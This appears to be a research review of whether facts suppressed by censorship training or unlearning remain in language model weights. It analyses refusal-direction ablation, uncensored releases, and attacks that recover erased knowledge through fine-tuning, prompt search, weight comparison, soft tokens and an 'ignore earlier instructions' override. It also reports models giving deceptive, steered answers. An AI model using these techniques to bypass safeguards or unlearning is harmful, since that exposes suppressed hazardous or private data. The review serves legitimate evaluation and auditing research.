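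An experiment could settle this by computing the refusal direction from refused and answered questions about the same events, deleting it exactly at every layer, and checking whether Pearl Harbor still appears. Frank's replication doesn't do this. It used ten new questions because some of the original ones had served both to choose the strength and to test it. The model refused none of the ten beforehand, so there were no refusals to remove.

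Neither reading implies that Qwen3-8B lacks the facts. If the facts are entangled with the censorship signal, they are in the weights but this method can't recover them.

### Smaller doses

Frank's *How Alignment Routes*, a follow-up from April 2026, used a gentler intervention on Qwen3-8B. It subtracted a fixed amount from the component along the direction, instead of multiplying that component, and raised the amount in steps from 0 to 50. The test had 120 questions, eight on each of 15 subjects.

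With nothing subtracted, the model refused all eight questions about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112. As the dose subtracted rose, the Tiananmen refusals fell steadily, reaching zero by a dose of 35. Frank also added the direction on matched questions about other countries, such as what happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989. At a dose of 50, the model refused 75% of the questions matched to those on Xinjiang. It never started refusing those matched to Hong Kong and Falun Gong, and gave steered answers instead.

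This is good evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it doesn't show that the new answers were true. Three language models sorted the answers into six categories and labelled those given at strong doses factual. No category covered answers that described the wrong event, so an accurate paragraph about Pearl Harbor might have been labelled factual. Human annotators checked a sample, but only to see whether each answer was a refusal, and Frank treats the finer categories as exploratory.

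*What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, a pseudonymous blog post, reports that subtracting the right direction in Qwen3.5-9B brought out the censored facts within a certain range of doses, while larger doses produced denial or propaganda. That would favour the second reading of the Pearl Harbor answers, though in a different model. The post also reports that the base model answered accurately about Tiananmen and the Tank Man when it was continuing a text. If other researchers confirm these results, they will be among the most direct evidence for masking, but for now they rest on this one post.

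Frank also looked for the components that start a refusal. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Frank tested the ten most promising by swapping their activity between a sensitive question and its harmless match. One head in layer 17 looked most like a trigger, and disabling it weakened five of six later heads. The swap had a small effect, about 1% of the gap between the two questions.

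In Phi-4-mini, where people scored the answers to harmful requests, disabling the equivalent head left 32 refusals out of 33, and disabling ten heads across several layers left eight. Refusal in that model evidently doesn't depend on any single head, so a model that still refuses after researchers delete one component may have others that also produce refusals.

### The same questions in Chinese

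The March study's comparison of languages is better evidence for masking. Frank asked 32 politically sensitive questions in English and 16 in Chinese. GLM-Z1, one of the two Zhipu models, answered all the English questions accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused to answer questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The weights were the same in both languages, so they contained the facts the model refused to give in Chinese.

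The table shows how often each model refused and gives a steering score for its other Chinese answers, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Chinese | Steering in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0% | 18.8% | 3.75 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% | 18.8% | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0% | 18.8% | 1.83 |
| R1 imitation | 0% | 12.5% | 3.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.33 |
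| Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |

The percentages overstate the effect of language because the English questions ranged from neutral to provocative, while the Chinese questions were all accusatory or provocative. This difference in wording could explain the gap between languages for Phi-4-mini, which Frank found to refuse only provocative wording, but not the gap for GLM-Z1, which answered the provocative questions in English.

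Counting refusals also misses most of the difference between models. Human reviewers of Chinese answers from four models classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as propaganda and 3% as accurate, compared with 0% and 88% for GLM-4-9B. They classed 78% of the R1 imitation's answers as propaganda and none as accurate, although Naseh and colleagues found that such imitations almost never dodged questions in English.

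Each model answered only 16 different Chinese questions, and results from such small sets can be misleading. In a separate screen of 46 models, Frank compared how often each one censored questions about China and equivalent questions about other countries. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind, but only 9 points with 32 of each.

### From refusals to steered answers

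Frank argues that Qwen models have moved from refusing questions to steering their answers. On the 16 Chinese questions, Qwen2.5-7B (2024) refused once, Qwen3-8B (2025) refused four times, and the two Qwen3.5 models (2026) never did. Over the same period the steering score rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.00.

Refusals rose before they fell, and steering was already near the top of the scale in 2024, so the newest models stopped refusing but kept steering. In the follow-up, refusals on 24 questions also rose and then fell, from 4% to 33% to 0%, but Qwen2.5's steering score was only 2.62. The scores are rough. They come from one Google model, which in another test labeled 43 answers evasive when a human coder agreed on only 14. The Google model also tagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short stock replies, as close to refusals.

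China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) provides some independent support for the general picture. It describes supplying the start of a Qwen3 model's reasoning so that the model would continue with the guidelines it was following. The model listed rules such as keeping the answer positive, concentrating on China's achievements and avoiding negative statements. These rules describe the steered answers well, but the model could have made them up, so the list doesn't prove that Alibaba trained it on them.

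Stopping a model from refusing may not help recover suppressed facts. Qwen3.5 doesn't refuse, but its answers still follow the official line. Refusing and following the official line may be related inside the model, because Casademunt and colleagues found that deleting Qwen3-32B's refusal direction also made it contradict fewer facts.

### Which statement the model finds more probable

Researchers can also avoid the model's answers altogether and measure the probability it gives to a true statement and to false ones. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, wrote 31 true statements on subjects censored in China, along with false alternatives that follow the official line. The score is

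margin = log p(true statement) − log p(most probable false statement)

where the log-probability of a statement is the sum over its tokens. A positive margin means that the model finds the truth more probable. One true statement was that the Chinese government deployed military forces against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The alternatives included a patriotic celebration that ended peacefully. The margin was +17.96, so the model gave the true statement about 60 million times the probability of its closest rival. (Ratios of this size are common for whole sentences, because small differences multiply over many tokens.)

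The model preferred the truth on 14 of the 31 facts. It did so on eight of the nine statements Sanchez classed as neutral, but on only one of the five classed as provocative. Sanchez concludes that the model has learned the facts and suppresses them as the framing grows more hostile.

That doesn't follow, because the statements at each level are about different facts. The neutral one on Tiananmen concerns the use of troops, while the provocative one says that China censors discussion of the massacre, and a model could know the first fact without knowing the second. The sums also favour shorter statements. The model tested, Qwen3-8B-Base, has had no post-training, so censorship training can't have lowered any of these probabilities. If something shifted them towards the official version, it was probably the pretraining text.

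Before any chat training, Qwen3-8B-Base strongly preferred the true account of Tiananmen in 1989 to three false ones. This shows recognition rather than recall, but it makes it less likely that Qwen3-8B wrote about Pearl Harbor because it had never learned about Tiananmen.

Sanchez then trained a small add-on, 786,432 parameters placed after the model's last layer, to favour the true statements, using 15 of the facts for training and the other 16 for testing. In models of three sizes, the add-on got all the training facts right, which shows only that it learned what it was taught. It also got between 11% and 39% of the test facts right, which would be evidence of recovery if it beat the unaided model. Sanchez reports that the unaided model scored 6.5% on the test facts. But the 8-billion-parameter model passed 45% of the full set without help, and random halves of that set should average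 about the same. Unless something explains this gap, it isn't clear that the add-on improved results on facts it hadn't been trained on.

Sanchez also tried the add-on on a chat model with 14 billion parameters. When asked about Tiananmen, the original model called the events complex and sensitive and referred the user to historical sources. The quoted part of the reply with the add-on is franker, describing widespread protests and people's political and economic concerns, but it doesn't mention soldiers or deaths.

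### Models released as uncensored

Some companies publish versions of censored models with the censorship removed. In 2025 Perplexity, an American company that makes an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer the questions R1 refused. Because such training can include the answers, a correct reply from R1 1776 doesn't show that R1 knew the fact.

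R1 1776 is more informative about the censorship itself. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for subjects a model won't discuss. The program writes the start of the model's reply so that the model goes on to name such subjects, then uses each one to look for more. On Tulu-3-8B, a model whose safety-training data is public, it found 31 of 36 refused topics within 1,000 prompts. The researchers then ran it on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. That model answered freely, but a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, again produced refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

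Rounding a model's weights can't teach it what the Chinese Communist Party censors, so the censorship must have survived Perplexity's training in some form. The rounding changed the weights only slightly, but that was enough to bring it back. Training a model to stop refusing can therefore mask its censorship without removing it, much as DeepSeek's training made a model withhold facts that remained in its weights.

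Interpretic AI released an edited version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October 2026. According to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the company asked both versions Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the original's 113 answers on sensitive subjects to be censored (86.7%), compared with 4 of the edited model's 113 (3.5%).

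The drop is very large, and a weight edit that left the facts unchanged would produce it. But Interpretic, which publishes the edited model, also measured the drop, and anoni.net had found no outside replication as of 1 November. The company describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and provides no paper or code, so nobody else can tell whether the edit added any facts. It also doesn't name the model used as the judge or say whether a person checked any of the judgements.

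Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. Qwen3-8B's account of Pearl Harbor, for example, was substantive, and a judge checking only for censorship might well have passed it.

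## Whether facts erased after training come back

Perplexity and Interpretic edited finished models to make them say more, while unlearning edits them to make them say less. A developer might try unlearning after finding dangerous biological information in the training text, or because someone has a legal right to have their personal data deleted. Ren and colleagues point out that data protection law may require real removal, while suppression may be enough for a developer worried about harmful answers.

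### Two ways to erase

Gradient ascent is training in reverse, which raises the loss on the unwanted text. Pushing a token's probability p down from 0.5 to 0.001 raises its loss, −log p, from 0.69 to 6.9. The loss has no upper limit, so the training can go on damaging the model long after it has made the fact improbable. Developers therefore usually add ordinary training on text whose content the model should keep, and minimise

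L = −L_forget + λ L_retain

where λ sets how much the second kind of text counts. Researchers call this version gradient difference. Another variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), slows the reverse training down so that the model is less likely to collapse.

Ren and colleagues class these as methods meant to remove knowledge. But the loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, and training starts from weights that contain the fact. A small change in the last layers that keeps the fact from reaching the output would lower its probability just as well as deleting it.

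RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts on the model's internal activity instead. It picks a layer and a fixed random vector u, and minimises

L = ‖h − c·u‖² on unwanted text + α‖h − h₀‖² on other text

Here h is the activity at that layer, h₀ is the original model's activity on the same text, and c and α are settings. When the text is about an unwanted subject, the later layers receive something close to noise and can't produce a sensible answer. The model can learn to recognise the subject and scramble the signal without any change to the weights that store the facts, so Ren and colleagues class RMU as a suppression method.

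### Training on some erased facts to recover others

The standard attack on an unlearned model was to fine-tune it on the erased material, but this also teaches it the facts, so the attack can't show whether the model had retained them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a method that avoids this problem.

They began with a definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has really removed that date, the weights it leaves behind should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from those it would have left if the true date had been 1949. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, removal means

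I(U(θ); Y) = 0

This is the same mutual information that limits what a model can infer from filtered text. Nobody can calculate it for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack.

The developer erases a large set of facts. The attacker gets most of them, called T, fine-tunes the unlearned model on them and then tests it on the rest, called V. If the model's answers about V improve, the fine-tuning must have undone a general suppression of facts, because it included no fact from V.

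Suppose a developer erases the dates of 1,000 events, of which 800 go into T and 200 into V. The test offers four dates for each event. Before the attack, the unlearned model gets 56 of the 200 right, or 28%, which is close to guessing. After fine-tuning on T, it gets 144 right, or 72%. The original model, given the same fine-tuning, gets 160 right, or 80%. Then

recovery rate = 72 / 80 = 90%

This measure slightly overstates how much the attacker recovers, because a model that knew none of the dates would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. Subtracting that 25% from both scores gives (72 − 25) / (80 − 25), or 85%.

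In the main experiment, Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and questions from the WMDP set on biology and hacking. T had 628 questions and V had 157. They erased the facts with gradient difference, with RMU, and by training the model on wrong answers. They chose settings that reduced its accuracy by no more than 5% on material it was supposed to keep. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets.

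More aggressive erasing hardly helped. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that the model's accuracy on the material it should have kept fell to 25%, the level of guessing, fine-tuning on T still brought back most of its knowledge of the years. So the need to preserve other abilities doesn't explain why the facts survived.

### Why the two sets must be independent

The test works only if T contains no clues to V. If T included the year a king was crowned and V included the year his predecessor died, fine-tuning on T would teach the answer. WMDP had this problem, including nearly identical questions about the same car software. Deeb and Roger removed such pairs, along with questions that tested a skill, and their strict filter kept only 785 of 3,260 questions. They also can't apply the test to a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems always helps with others.

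They also made up random names and birth years so that no fact could be inferred from the others. As a check, they took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and fine-tuned it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, only slightly above guessing.

But Llama had never read these birthdays, so the researchers had to fine-tune it on them before erasing them, and the results changed. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. By this test, those two methods came close to removing the facts, because even if the original model had scored 100%, their accuracy would be below 35%, not much better than that of the model that had never seen the birthdays.

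Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts through shallow changes to the weights that are easy to reverse, which fits the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues found. But Deeb and Roger tried only one set of such facts, and the result was sensitive to details. The attack did recover the information in an earlier version, in which some names had accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust benchmarks such as TOFU, in which developers teach a model facts about invented authors and then erase those facts. Facts about a real event, which appear in thousands of training documents, are probably harder to erase.

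The test can also miss facts. A method that hid each fact separately, in a different part of the network, might survive fine-tuning on T without having removed anything. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case like this. They taught a model birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then erased some of them while changing only the second half, so the erased birthdays had to still be in the weights. Accuracy on those fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep was 82%. Fine-tuning on T brought accuracy on the erased birthdays back to 83%. This confirms that reverse training can hide a fact without touching the layers that store it, though it doesn't rule out that another method could hide facts better.

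### Ordinary web text

An attacker may be able to recover erased knowledge without training the model on any of the erased facts. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tried to erase all knowledge of biology from two models, using RMU and a form of gradient ascent, and then fine-tuned the models on general web text. The table gives the percentage of biology questions the models answered correctly.

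| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, gradient ascent | 64.6 | 7.4 | 64.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 64.6 | 9.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 69.6 | 11.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 69.6 | 13.6 | 69.5 |

(The unlearned models scored below the 25% that guessing would earn because they often failed to choose an option at all.)

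The fine-tuning took about 20 minutes on one high-end chip, and in most cases a tenth of it would have been enough. General web text contains some biology, but hardly enough to teach the subject in 100 steps. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia, those whose training text had been filtered learned nothing useful about the biology that had been removed. So the models that had biology erased after training must have kept nearly all of their knowledge of it.

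Someone could therefore undo unlearning by accident, for instance by training a downloaded model further for customer service. Jain and colleagues gave a similar warning about wrappers.

An attacker can sometimes recover erased facts without changing the weights. Shankar and colleagues describe an experiment that deleted directions in an unlearned model's internal activity, much as others have deleted the refusal direction. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The researchers concluded that unlearning was no more robust than ordinary safety training.

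### Prompts alone

Someone who uses a model through a company's website can't fine-tune it or delete anything inside it, so the relevant test is whether prompts can bring the facts back. Doshi and Stickland reported that rephrasing the questions or adding solved examples raised accuracy by as much as 1,750%, from 1.0% to 17.8%. That is still worse than guessing and probably shows mainly that the model had started answering. Their results on biology are more convincing. After gradient ascent was used to erase the facts, Llama 3 scored 11.7%, but it scored 39.6% when the prompt began with five solved chemistry questions.

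Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods with a range of reworded prompts. They assumed an attacker could see a model's answers and the probabilities it gave to the options, but not its weights. Only ELM clearly failed. It had cut a model's score on WMDP biology from 66.5% to about 30%, but the score rose back to 57.3% when unrelated filler text in another language came before the question.

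RMU, PB&J and representation rerouting held up against every rewording and left general ability about the same. Gradient difference, TAR, RepNoise and a version of RMU with adversarial training also held up, but these models had become worse at other subjects, and that damage may partly explain the result.

Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge from RMU models by fine-tuning, as did Doshi and Stickland, so Jang and colleagues go too far in describing RMU as robust removal. Jang and colleagues also trained probes on the RMU model's internal activity and found nothing, but RMU scrambles that activity, so a fact could remain in the weights without any probe detecting it.

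### Searching for the right prompt

A fixed list of rewordings is a weak attack, so *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for prompts that recover erased answers. One language model rewrites the question, and the program scores how much of the erased answer the unlearned model reveals. The program builds the next round from the most promising prompts, up to a limit of 4,220 prompts per question. The attacker needs no access to the weights, but for multiple-choice questions it is given the probability of each option.

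The table shows the percentage of erased answers that the researchers recovered, first when they asked the plain question and then after the search. TOFU answers are free text, and WMDP answers are multiple choice.

| Method | TOFU, plain | TOFU, search | WMDP biology, plain | WMDP biology, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 0.5 | 22 | 32 | 93 |
| The same, by preference training | 0 | 22 | 28 | 69 |
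| NPO | 4.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 60 |
| SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 2 | 60 | 22 | 33 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 8.25 | 21 | 31 |

Gradient difference resisted recovery best on both tests. RMU, which the researchers tried only on TOFU, had a recovery rate of 16.5%. The order of the other methods depends on the test. SimNPO, for example, is the weakest on one and nearly the strongest on the other.

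The 93% is weak evidence that the knowledge survived, because the search stops as soon as the option marked correct becomes the most probable one. If a model knew nothing and each rewording made it pick one of the four options at random, it would pick the right one at least once in 20 rewordings with probability 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. Real rewordings don't change the model's choice this freely, or SimNPO would have scored far more than 33%. But Rybak and colleagues report no results for a model that never learned the material, so we can't tell how much of the 93% reflects knowledge.

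The model that writes the prompts is given the true answer. It is instructed not to reveal it, but one of the published prompts names the city that unlearning was supposed to erase from the target model. Some of the successful multiple-choice prompts also change the question enough to make a different option more plausible. The TOFU results are harder to explain by luck because the answers are whole sentences about invented people, but hints in the prompts could account for some of these results.

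### Comparing the copies before and after

Unlearning can help an attacker identify what was erased. *TRACE* (2026) assumes an attacker who has the weights from before and after unlearning but doesn't know what the developer deleted. Developers often keep the earlier version to audit or reverse an update, and if the model is open-weight, anyone who downloaded that version also has a copy.

The attack first looks for tokens whose stored representations changed, since these probably occurred in the deleted text. It then assembles them into sentences to which the old model assigns a much higher probability than the new one does. With batches of eight deleted passages, the attack recovered between 61% and 96% of them word for word, depending on the model and on which of six forms of gradient ascent or NPO was used to erase them. For Llama 2 7B after gradient ascent on TOFU, it recovered 95%.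 A similar search that used only the old model recovered 29%.

In one test, an attacker with access to the weights recovered 76% of the passages, while an attacker who could see both models' token probabilities but not their weights recovered 55%. Adding noise during unlearning reduced how much the attacker recovered but also made the unlearning less effective. Retraining without the deleted text protected it far better, although the attack still reconstructed a small share.

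That last result shows why *TRACE* says little about what an unlearned model still holds. A retrained model holds nothing about the deleted text, so any text recovered must have come from the old copy, and the new one helped the attacker locate it. The attack is still a privacy risk, since a person's deletion request could lead an attacker to their data. The models had learned the passages by fine-tuning, and the attack worked better the more often they had trained on them, so it might recover much less of a text that a model trained on only once, in pretraining.

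### Damage to facts nobody asked to erase

Facts share weights, so erasing one can damage others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) exploited this in an attack on the developer, described in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. The attacker wants a model to forget something that can't be named in a deletion request, such as a company or an ethnic group. So the attacker requests the deletion of permitted items whose internal representations overlap with the target's. These items need not be obviously related to the target. After one such set of deletions, a model repeated the word "known" over and over when asked what Nintendo was.

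Attackers with access to the weights lowered the target's score for correct answers by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores on unrelated items fell by 0.08. Deleting the same number of items at random lowered the target's score by only 0.05. Attackers without the weights could use a related model to choose which items to delete, and often did nearly as well. Neither gradient ascent nor NPO prevented the attack.

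The proposed defence recovered some erased facts, though it wasn't designed to. After unlearning, the developer retrains the model on the facts it lost by accident, while continuing to suppress the facts meant to be erased and trying to separate the representations of the two sets. On Llama 3.1 8B, this restored most of the accidental losses but also some of the deliberately erased facts. In the worst case, the score for the erased facts had fallen from 0.830 to 0.294 and rose again to 0.585, recovering more than half of the loss despite the continued suppression. The scores include easy questions, such as what category something belongs to, and some of the rise may only mean that the model could write sentences again. But the retraining didn't teach the model these facts, so the model had probably retained at least some of them after unlearning.

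### What it is worth to raise the cost

Defenders of unlearning can accept most of this and still want to use it. Deeb and Roger themselves say that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can stop users from fine-tuning, in which case RMU's resistance to prompts is useful. For an open-weight model, undoing unlearning takes only 20 minutes of training on web text, so it matters whether newer methods make this harder.

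Some erased facts do come back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method whose models relearned erased TOFU facts more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know", though faster than a retrained model. High scores on the usual measures don't guarantee that facts stay erased. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.97 for its own method on one TOFU test, against 0.83 for the next best, but both methods did worse when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the erased text.

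An unlearned model can also resist relearning because unlearning damaged its general behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the material they were supposed to have lost. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some of the versions that regained little had never changed much during unlearning, while the general behaviour of others had already collapsed.

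One explanation for the fragility, described by Shankar and colleagues, is that NPO leaves a model in a state where a slight change in the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. Researchers have responded by training the model to withstand the most damaging small change to its weights. Lee and colleagues tested a method of this kind, along with RepNoise, and found that longer fine-tuning overcame both. Deeb and Roger also overcame RepNoise once they had searched widely enough for a good learning rate.

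Lee and colleagues first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model with random weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs. Because the copy learns from those outputs rather than inheriting the old weights, it mostly doesn't pick up what the first model still stores but never expresses. In small models trained on Korean or multiplication, the copies relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the suppressed originals did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it.

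Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise and β scales the noise. With α = 0, nothing changes, and with α = 1 only noise is left. The model then learns to imitate its undamaged self. The greater the damage, the more slowly the unwanted ability came back, and the longer the repair took. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered text, for 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to sort all of it.

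The results were weaker on a real model. Lee and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 2 2B with the WMDP questions, shrinking the weights by a quarter and adding no noise. The model became more resistant to relearning but lost 4.88% on a general knowledge test, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers blame the repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original corpus. They expect that a large developer could use much more, which is plausible, but they haven't shown that this would solve the problem.

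*DUET* (2026) also trains a model to copy a suppressed one, in this case a model prompted not to discuss Harry Potter. When the researchers told the prompted model to ignore earlier instructions, its score on questions about the books rose from 4.5 to 37.6, almost its score without the original prompt. The same instruction raised the trained copy's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. But the copy started from the original model's weights and was attacked only with a prompt, so it may well still contain facts from the books.

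Many developers distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and unlearning first adds little to the cost. It is less clear whether this would remove a fact such as the date of a massacre, because Lee and colleagues got their best results with skills. A more direct test would be to erase a few hundred independent facts before distillation, then fine-tune the smaller model on some of them to see if the others return.

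## How to tell recovered knowledge from taught, guessed or invented answers

If the erased facts returned in that experiment, researchers would still have to show that the facts came from the smaller model's weights. A correct answer can also come from the prompt, the form of the question or luck. When a model gives no correct answer, the test may have been too weak to elicit one.

### Prompts that carry the answer

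An attacker with access to a model's weights can add a few "soft tokens" to a question. Each is a set of numbers that the attacker chooses directly instead of using those of a real token, so it doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker adjusts these numbers step by step to make the wanted answer more probable.

Earlier studies had used soft token attacks to argue that unlearned models still held the erased material. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also tried the attack on a model that had never learned the material, in this case TOFU's facts about invented authors. A Llama 2 model trained on those facts needed 2.95 soft tokens on average to produce an answer, seven unlearned versions needed between 3.06 and 3.40, and the model that had never seen the facts needed 3.07. None of these differences was statistically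 significant, and with a longer search one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

The attack can even produce meaningless text. A single soft token made a model output 150 random characters, and ten produced more than 400. Each character came from a set of 94, so 150 of them contain 150 × log₂ 94, or about 983 bits. One soft token in Llama 2 7B consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. The attack in effect writes the answer into the prompt in a form nobody can read, so it doesn't count as recovery. The attacker also has to know the answer beforehand.

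This isn't evidence that unlearning works, because unlearning fails against attacks that don't supply the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that searches limited to real words may be better for auditing because such searches are weaker, but they didn't test this.

### Questions that give themselves away

Random guessing on the four-option WMDP biology questions should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. They also showed three language models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the correct option for the same 405 of the 1,273 questions.

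The filtered models got 49% and 57% of those 405 questions right, but only about 34% of the other 868. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used only the 868 for their main multiple-choice scores.

Some of those questions can still be guessed from the options alone, because a question stayed in the set unless all three models had guessed it. Llama 3.3, the best guesser, got 54.67% of the full set (696 questions) right without seeing the questions. Subtracting the 405 that were removed leaves 291 out of 868, or 33.5%. The filtered models scored hardly better than that even when they could see the questions, so their scores may reflect no surviving knowledge of the filtered material. The comparison is rough, since Llama 3.3 is about ten times as large and may know enough biology to recognise a true statement among the options.

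A model could also score badly because it has seen few multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model and the unfiltered one on 98,764 general multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed at roughly 10 points.

### What a probe can separate

Frank trained probes to distinguish politically sensitive prompts from matched ordinary ones, and they were 100% accurate in all nine models. But probes that distinguished food prompts from technology prompts were also 100% accurate, as were probes trained on the political prompts with randomly shuffled labels.

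A straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper however they are labeled, unless the points lie in a row. More generally, a flat boundary in d dimensions can divide d + 1 points in any way, barring similar alignments. Frank had 48 prompts and, in Qwen3-8B, 4,096 dimensions, so a flat boundary would be expected to separate the prompts however they were labeled.

The probe therefore has to work on prompts it wasn't trained on. On such prompts, the accuracy of probes trained with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, which is chance, while probes trained with the true labels were 73–100% accurate, depending on the model. When Frank trained probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on a sixth, they mostly still worked. So the models represent political sensitivity in general. But a model could recognise that a question about Tiananmen is sensitive without holding any fact about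 what happened there.

Probes for truth have a similar weakness. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe may reject a false statement because the model is uncertain about it, which doesn't mean that the model holds the right answer. They therefore score how well a method ranks all the plausible answers to one question:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer ranks above the incorrect one) / (all such pairs)

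One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The list had two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by their probability put three pairs in the right order, so K = 3/8, below the 4/8 that random ranking would average. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave 5/8, and a probe trained on other questions gave 8/8.

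### Tests that miss what is there

If a model states a fact with probability p each time it answers, the chance that n answers all omit it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 26%, there is still a 5% chance that ten answers all omit the fact. With a thousand answers, the chance is 5% when p is 0.3%. Drawing more than a thousand may add little. When Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from one model to each question about who wrote a book, the last 200 added only 0.003 to the total probability covered.

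Changing a question can recover more knowledge than repeating it. Chen and colleagues examined a well-known version of Llama 2 from which its developers had tried to erase Harry Potter. They recovered all the erased information by rewording the questions by hand and using the ordinary chat format. They suspect the developers had fitted the unlearning to one particular page layout. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) takes facts that a model stated correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards, and checks whether the model can still recognise them in a more constrained test. A tester who asked only open questions would have counted all these facts as lost.

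The language of the questions also matters, since GLM-Z1 answered questions in English that it refused in Chinese. Counting only refusals would miss the suppression in Qwen3.5, which never refused Frank's Chinese questions but followed the official line throughout.

Small sets of questions can reverse a result. With eight questions of each kind, Baidu's ERNIE appeared to censor questions about other countries 50 percentage points more often than those about China. With 32 of each, it censored the questions about China 74 points more often.

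### Refusing and lying

A refusal is easy to recognise, so an auditor can keep asking until the model answers. If a model answers only 5% of the time, 60 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one answer. If a model lies instead of refusing, it answers every time, and the auditor has to work out which answers are true.

One investigator who knew nothing about Falun Gong tried to learn about it by questioning a Qwen3 model with no web search. The model's answers included a promise not to lie, along with invented details such as an organiser jailed for seven years for defrauding followers. The investigator came to believe that Falun Gong was a small group whose members had faced ordinary criminal charges. It had tens of millions of practitioners at its peak, and international investigations have documented mass detention and torture.

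Another case concerned a driver who killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai in November 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K2 first denied that the attack had happened, then gave the wrong month and added a stabbing. It answered that there was no official record of the driver's fate, and the people questioning it concluded that it lacked this information. Later, an automated investigator supplied the opening words of a reply, and the model completed it with the driver's name and the correct date of his execution. Another reply wrongly described his SUV as a truck. An auditor with no other source could not have known that the execution date was right and the truck was wrong.

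### Auditing without the answers

An auditor who doesn't know the truth can check whether a model's answers agree, on the theory that true answers will be consistent and invented ones will vary. This works for confabulation but fails when training has taught the model one particular falsehood.

Suppose each answer is either true or a standard lie, and the answers are independent. If 60% are true, the majority of 11 answers will be right 75% of the time. If only 40% are true, the majority will be wrong 75% of the time, and taking more answers will make a wrong majority more likely. Real models can give more false answers than true ones. In the study by Casademunt and colleagues, the smaller Qwen model contradicted many more of the reference facts than it stated.

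Comparing a model's answers across languages helps if the developer censored one language more heavily than another. It also helps to compare answers obtained by different methods if those methods disturb the model in different ways, because a lie that depends on the chat format shouldn't appear without it. But if thousands of documents in the pretraining text repeat a falsehood, the model may give it in every language and under every method, and would probably also approve it when asked to judge its own answers.

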